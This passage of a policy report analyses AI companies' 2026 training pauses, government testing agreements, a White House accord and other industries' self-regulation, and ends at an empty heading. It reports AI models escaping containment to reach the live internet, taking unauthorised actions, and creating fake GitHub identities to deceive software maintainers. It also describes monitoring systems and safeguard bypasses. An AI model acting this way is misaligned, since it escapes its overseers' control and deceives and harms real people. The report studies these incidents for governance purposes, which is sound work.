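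Neither customer checks nor staged release could have prevented these incidents, because they happened during testing and no customer was involved.

Internal use also affects the speed of the race. According to the Associated Press, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A company could therefore withhold its best model from customers and still use it to build a better one. To slow this process, known as recursive self-improvement, a company has to limit training or its own use of the model.

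### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Both companies did limit training in 2026.

| Company | What it paused or delayed | Timing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible cyber abilities |
| Anthropic | Some training and cybersecurity tests | Reported 1 September | Unauthorised actions by its models |
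| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | Security of the weights, and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Disclosed 30 November | Misuse classifiers not good enough |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to research better ones | First 14 days after training | Trial of a limit on recursive self-improvement |

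According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), OpenAI had begun slowing Astra by 7 August, when it said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after its July disclosures, and briefly stopped its own tests.

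OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face break-in proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was meant to use only a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI said in a statement that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). The incident illustrates that even a well-structured safety case fails if one of its assumptions is false.

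The monitoring worked better than the containment. An automated system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI permanently stopped the run, then paused other work on its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break it. ChatGPT and the API stayed open throughout, as 北京商报 notes, so the company lost research time but could keep selling. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

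OpenAI's pauses show that a company will stop briefly to fix a serious problem, but they are weak evidence that it would slow down for longer to protect the public. OpenAI was repairing known faults, and any company has selfish reasons to stop a system it can't contain, because an escaped model can damage the company's network or expose it to lawsuits.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted "a higher standard of safety" before training the next generation. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to working on safety and security. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders,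 according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's halt to general releases is a separate measure, as is the limit it placed on its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei describing both measures as costly.

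Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic changed its plans. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who include people from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, may be able to check the claim, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings.

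Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. Many things affect a share price in one day, so this doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it counts against the prediction by Hermle and Leicht that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that hurt their returns, although a six-week delay is a mild test.

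### How much a six-week delay slows progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments and looking for better methods, so the next training run will start late but may be more efficient. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic expects this work to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

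Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. The delay could use up a noticeable part of Anthropic's lead while giving everyone else only a few more days to prepare, which is why a company would hesitate to delay alone.

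The 14-day wait could matter more than the longer delay because it applies each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. Lifland's group projects that if the wait stays in place throughout a period of rapid progress, it will postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests that laws require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group projects would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For this projection, the group generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

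### Whether a careful company changes its rivals

A company that slows down alone may still do some good if others copy it. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the tables, this raises the reward for pausing and could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

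Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, but that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate". Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some of whom argue that it has brought the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

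The hiring example is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing more test results. But a company that copies a training delay gives up part of its lead, and the risk of disappointing a few recruits is unlikely to outweigh that loss. OpenAI's September pause came before Anthropic's delay and had a different cause, so it wasn't imitation.

### Asking governments for a way to slow down

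Employees of the leading companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to TNW's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

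The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) describes its purpose as making a slowdown possible if one becomes necessary, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter was easy to sign because it required no company to give up anything. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if companies and governments wait to develop these tools until they need to coordinate, they will fail or have to use much worse methods.

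Anthropic had raised the problem of verification in June, the month before the letter. The difficulty of verifying a slowdown depends on what the companies agree to. A limit on the compute they use for AI research would be relatively easy to check, because inspectors can count chips and measure the power they use. A promise to delay one large training run would be harder to check, because the company could use the same chips for smaller experiments. A promise that safeguards are good enough would be the hardest to verify, because experts may disagree about the same evidence.

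Amodei, who is also calling for legislation, prefers to block the training or release of highly capable models until their safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for improving safety. Lifland prefers limits on compute. OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. It wants the earliest check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

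Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how many countries must take part. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to cooperate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The pause would help show whether China is in an assurance game, in which it would prefer to slow down if it trusted the United States to do the same.

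### What rivals may tell each other

The companies already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats against them and potentially dangerous capabilities.

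This kind of exchange helps when other companies are likely to repeat one company's mistake. If a model gets out of one company's test environment, other developers can look for the same weakness in theirs. But the exchange doesn't reveal when a rival will start its next training run or whether a promised pause is real, which is what a company in an assurance game most needs to know.

Competition law makes this information risky to share. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts usually find the agreement illegal without considering whether it had benefits. A joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement, especially if it kept customers waiting for better products.

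A safety motive may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a group of competitors could not justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

A company may lawfully pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It has to be more careful about announcing that it will pause if a particular rival does. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to offer its only major competitor a truce in a price war. The commission acted even though it did not allege that the competitor had accepted. A cautious lawyer might advise against offering to delay a dangerous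 model, even though that is very different from offering to raise prices.

Companies have legally safer ways to cooperate than a joint pause. They can lobby together for a law that would restrict them all, because US courts generally protect joint petitions to the government. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter took this form. They can also write technical safety standards together, or describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect a joint pause, since the Supreme Court rejected that defence in a 1940 case about oil prices. For firm protection, the companies would need an exemption from Congress.

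## What do voluntary agreements with governments add?

Rival companies take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down, but each is free to make an agreement with a government. By December 2026 the leading American developers had let government institutes test their models, discussed an early-access framework with the White House, and signed an accord with President Trump. To judge these agreements, it helps to ask whether they change what companies do, which companies they cover, whether companies keep them when that is expensive, and whether outsiders can check.

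### What government testers receive and publish

CAISI, the US testing centre, works under agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

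CAISI can test a model before its release and again afterwards. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions show what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Testers also need the finished version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

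The public sees only some of the results. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI, the UK institute, has published detailed results for several American models.

AISI also published an embarrassing result from a July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceived people who maintain real software. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and is building better network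 controls and live monitoring. The public learned of a serious problem in two leading models because a government body disclosed it. But AISI had not kept the models away from real targets, so government testing carries some of the same risks as company testing.

There is no well-documented case of either institute stopping or delaying a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking releases when CAISI signed its May agreements, although their reviews could influence how and when models came out. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test, and Anthropic released the model anyway. AISI had not completed the jailbreak, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would ignore a clear failure. The one prominent model that a developer shelved over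 test results was GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of OpenAI's own standards.

The agreements also leave gaps in coverage. CAISI can test a foreign open-weight model without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only after the weights are public. By then the results can no longer affect the release.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The June order set out to make early government access more systematic. The text published by the White House describes three steps that a developer can choose to take:

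1. The developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which are meant to include organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

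The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a company plans to give a model to security firms on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if officials find a danger. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, criticised this omission and objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

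The order's bar on licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, which officials may not read as authorising a mandatory licence. It doesn't take away any power they have under other laws, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with these companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions*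 (2026).

People familiar with the discussions have described parts of the framework. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which would exclude the Chinese releases that worry US officials most. Some makers of open models fear this exclusion could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

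Under one reported provision, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access during the review. This restriction could matter more than the testing. None of the other agreements with governments directly restricts internal use. A 30-day limit would be longer than the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new frontier model for research. But staff could have been using a nearly finished model for months before the company submitted it, so the limit might come too late to slow research much.

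It is also unclear who takes part. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but no participant had publicly described a final agreement, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, it may have changed little for companies that already worked with CAISI.

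Campus Technology notes that a detailed public benchmark for hacking ability could help criminals judge and improve their own systems, which is a good reason to keep the test itself secret. It is a weaker reason to hide the list of participants, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the number of models reviewed. The June order classified the test but not the framework.

Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to comply. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified threshold. Foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. Government systems would also store sensitive details about many companies' models, and the Congressional Research Service identifies these systems as a possible target for attackers.

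### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic learned that the US government could take a frontier model off the market within days of its release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order on voluntary testing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
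| Late June | Commerce lets about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm describes it as the first known use of US export controls to restrict a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

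Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey the order only by shutting both models off for everyone. A passport check at login would not have solved the problem, because many requests reach a model through an API, from another company's software or an automated agent, and Anthropic may not know which person is behind them. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it therefore also cut off American organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their networks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

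Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and CAISI's researchers tested it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", as quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Government testing probably helped Anthropic return a model to the market.

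The shutdown stopped customers from using a frontier model while the developer strengthened its safeguards. No voluntary agreement has been shown to do the same. The safety benefit is less certain because, by Anthropic's account, attackers could already get the same results from an open-weight model.

### Whether companies can really refuse

A company that considers declining a voluntary review now knows that Commerce can suspend its model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the June arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner used similar words. Ropes & Gray predicted milder, informal pressure on companies that stay out, arguing that a voluntary scheme tends to become the standard of care that others expect when most of an industry joins.

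The arrangement still differs from a licence. A company that needs a licence can't release a model until officials approve it, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 without seeking approval and lost access to the market only later. There is also no evidence that the government acted because Anthropic had refused to cooperate. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI and had called the June order "an important step" on the day Trump signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

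That history weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a cooperative company can still lose its newest models three days after launch. Avoiding lost sales would not be enough reason to join either, since a review could delay a launch by up to 30 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19. However, a sudden shutdown also disrupts customers who have already built products on the model, and a company can't know in advance that the shutdown will be short. Some of the review could run alongside the company's own final tests, which would reduce the delay.

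The threat of compulsion could make voluntary testing more effective if companies knew what would trigger it, since they would have a reason to find and fix the relevant faults before release. But they have to guess, because the threshold is classified, the framework is unpublished, and Anthropic said it had not received detailed reasons for the order. Companies may therefore concentrate on keeping good relations with officials rather than on making their models safer.

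Anthropic made the promise in Lutnick's letter while its two newest models were off the market, so the company had little choice. A commitment made under such pressure can still be useful, but it is poor evidence of what companies will promise freely.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, while Sundar Pichai represented Google and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits":

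- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

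The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which is legally safer for competitors than agreeing to delay their models. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord's best feature is that its controls begin during training, well before release. It responds directly to the summer's break-ins and concentrates on governance, where Stelling and colleagues found that company safety frameworks had the most room for improvement.

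The accord therefore changes more at some companies than at others. Anthropic already had outside evaluators and OpenAI had a board committee overseeing safety. xAI, which got an F in the AI Safety Index, probably has more to do.

A board committee may not be enough by itself. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord would give the people who run the controls a way to reach the board, but this helps only if the warning gets to the committee and its members are willing to overrule the executives.

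The accord's central weakness is its standard for audits. The auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a classifier to block 90% of requests for help with a weapon, the auditor only has to confirm that it blocks 90%, even if a safe system would need to block 99.9%. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers do not require a company to hold back a model that fails.

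Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord covers only its six signatories, which don't include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

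### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The table lists all the deadlines from Stan (2026), *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, and the main point each leaves open. The six companies listed include SpaceX rather than xAI.

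| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How independent the team must be |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
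| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance | Whether anyone outside will learn the result |

The accord's deadlines make it easier to check than the 2023 White House pledges. By early January outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The quality of the audits will be much harder to judge, because the companies choose their own auditors and none of the deadlines requires them to publish the findings. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are meant to monitor.

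None of this tests whether developers would keep to the accord when doing so is expensive. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little compared with delaying a model. The accord would be tested if an auditor reported a serious fault shortly before a planned launch. The public would learn what the company did next only if somebody disclosed the report.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends ways to strengthen the June order and argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Publishing audit results would partly address this concern. Companies could leave out details that would help an attacker, as Anthropic already does in its public risk reports.

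### The Dumfries House Principles and the Manchester Compact

Britain has produced a broader and vaguer set of promises. In autumn 2026 King Charles III invited people involved in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles that resulted. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

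The companies promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are also too general to test, since almost any developer can say that its models are honest by design. Outsiders could at least check xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty. The principles bring in Microsoft, which did not sign the White House accord, but they have not yet required any company to give something up.

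Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an agreement between governments as well. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The compact is only a proposal, so it has not changed what any company does. Its potential advantage is coverage, because the G20 includes both the United States and China, whose developers make nearly all the leading models. Shared rules on disclosing incidents would also help outsiders check on companies in more than one country. But the compact would affect developers only if each government asked or required its own companies to comply, and the US government has so far preferred to let companies police themselves.

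## When has self-governance worked in other industries, and are its conditions present in AI?

The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles are too new to have much of a record. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and DNA suppliers have policed themselves for much longer, and their results have varied widely.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. In principle a company could meet the requirement to keep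 reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies also graded their own progress, and ten years later the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

The best-known test of the programme is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a federal database of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each one's emissions were above or below that level.

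Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that membership didn't help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 only non-members improved faster than before. Membership may have worked as a "smoke screen" that made companies look alike to outsiders, who then directed their pressure at the companies that had not joined.

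The programme may have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant effect between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up by then. It also suggests that safety measures are in every plant's own interest. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms other people, so a programme without penalties would plausibly do more to prevent explosions than pollution.

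The association tried to fix the programme's weaknesses. In 1996 it introduced reviews by industry peers, but when campaigners contacted members two years later, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share information that the programme required them to make public. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent body and renew it every three years.

Critics of self-regulation usually ask for certification, but two studies found that it made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.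 Andrew King was more optimistic in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, reporting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic chemicals. The 2018 and 2019 studies deserve more weight because they measured emissions and accidents directly.

A likely reason for the disappointing result is that the certifiers examined management practices. A company can have excellent procedures for managing waste and still produce a lot of it.

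### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within nine months the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, the classic account of what followed, Rees considers it a surprising success. The title refers to the risk the utilities shared, since an accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

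The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are staff from other utilities who join for that inspection.
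2. The team spends two weeks at the plant, watching how people work and, where possible, how they start up and shut down the reactor.
3. INPO writes a report and grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. The utility documents how it will correct any problems.
4. At an annual conference, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot.

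The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, also charges less to insure the sites with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover, though none had tried by 2011.

INPO has no legal authority, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can fine a plant or close it. King and Lenox recount that Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel then condemned the utility's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case established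 INPO's authority, but only after more than three years and an order from the regulator.

The system is also secretive. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the NRC had decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. INPO argued that publishing its reports would make utilities defensive and less candid. The public had some protection because NRC inspectors at every plant could read INPO's reports and had to check that utilities had disclosed any serious problem.

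The National Commission reported that the nuclear industry had fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. INPO's contribution to this improvement is uncertain. Every utility belonged, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals, and the regulator was active throughout.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

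Biologists can design a DNA sequence on a computer and order it from a company. This is useful for medicine and agriculture, but someone could also order part of a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore compare each order with the sequences of known threats and check that the customer is a legitimate researcher. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which began in 2009, promise to do both. The consortium estimates that they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

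That figure overstates the protection, because a criminal will look for a supplier that doesn't screen, even though a researcher choosing for convenience will probably end up with one that does. Membership doesn't guarantee careful screening either. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, nearly all the suppliers shipped orders that good screening should have stopped. Screening also works best for threats that resemble known ones, as The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* points out, and AI tools are making unfamiliar designs easier to produce.

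The US government has tried to use its position as a buyer to encourage screening. Under a federal framework, gene synthesis suppliers had to meet screening requirements from 26 April 2025 to serve federally funded researchers, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. In May the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that tying research money to screening would spread the practice quickly through the market. But ARI wanted Congress to write the rule into law, because suppliers have less reason to invest in screening if the next administration may drop the requirement.

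Gene synthesis screening was still voluntary for most American orders in 2026. A Senate bill introduced on 29 January would make suppliers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The bill had not advanced by April. California was considering a similar bill, although a buyer could avoid a state law by ordering from outside the state. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes support from both parties and industry experts. A supplier that already pays for screening has good reason to support a mandate, because its competitors would then have to pay too.

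### A reputation that companies share

The three cases suggest four conditions under which self-governance works.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear operators | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Weaker, with no comparable disaster |
| Inspection by outsiders | None at first; certification from 2005 | Teams from other utilities, and the regulator's own inspectors | Mostly left to each supplier |
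| Cost of failing | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered by 2000 | Dearer insurance, lost jobs, a shutdown | Little |
| Threat of law | Distant | A regulator that can close plants | Bills pending |

AI companies only partly share a reputation. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved models from several of them, and the White House accord soon followed. But some developers present themselves as safer than their rivals, so another company's accident could win them customers. Nuclear utilities had no such prospect after Three Mile Island, because their industry stopped expanding in the United States for more than three decades. The break-ins did not stop the AI industry from expanding, and investors still bought Anthropic's shares a few months later.

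A shared reputation can also lead companies to work on their image instead of reducing harm. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who agree to catch fewer fish are protecting the stock they depend on, whereas chemical companies were protecting their public image, which they could improve without reducing pollution. AI developers could likewise improve the industry's image with principles and pledges that leave their models no safer.

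### Inspection by outsiders

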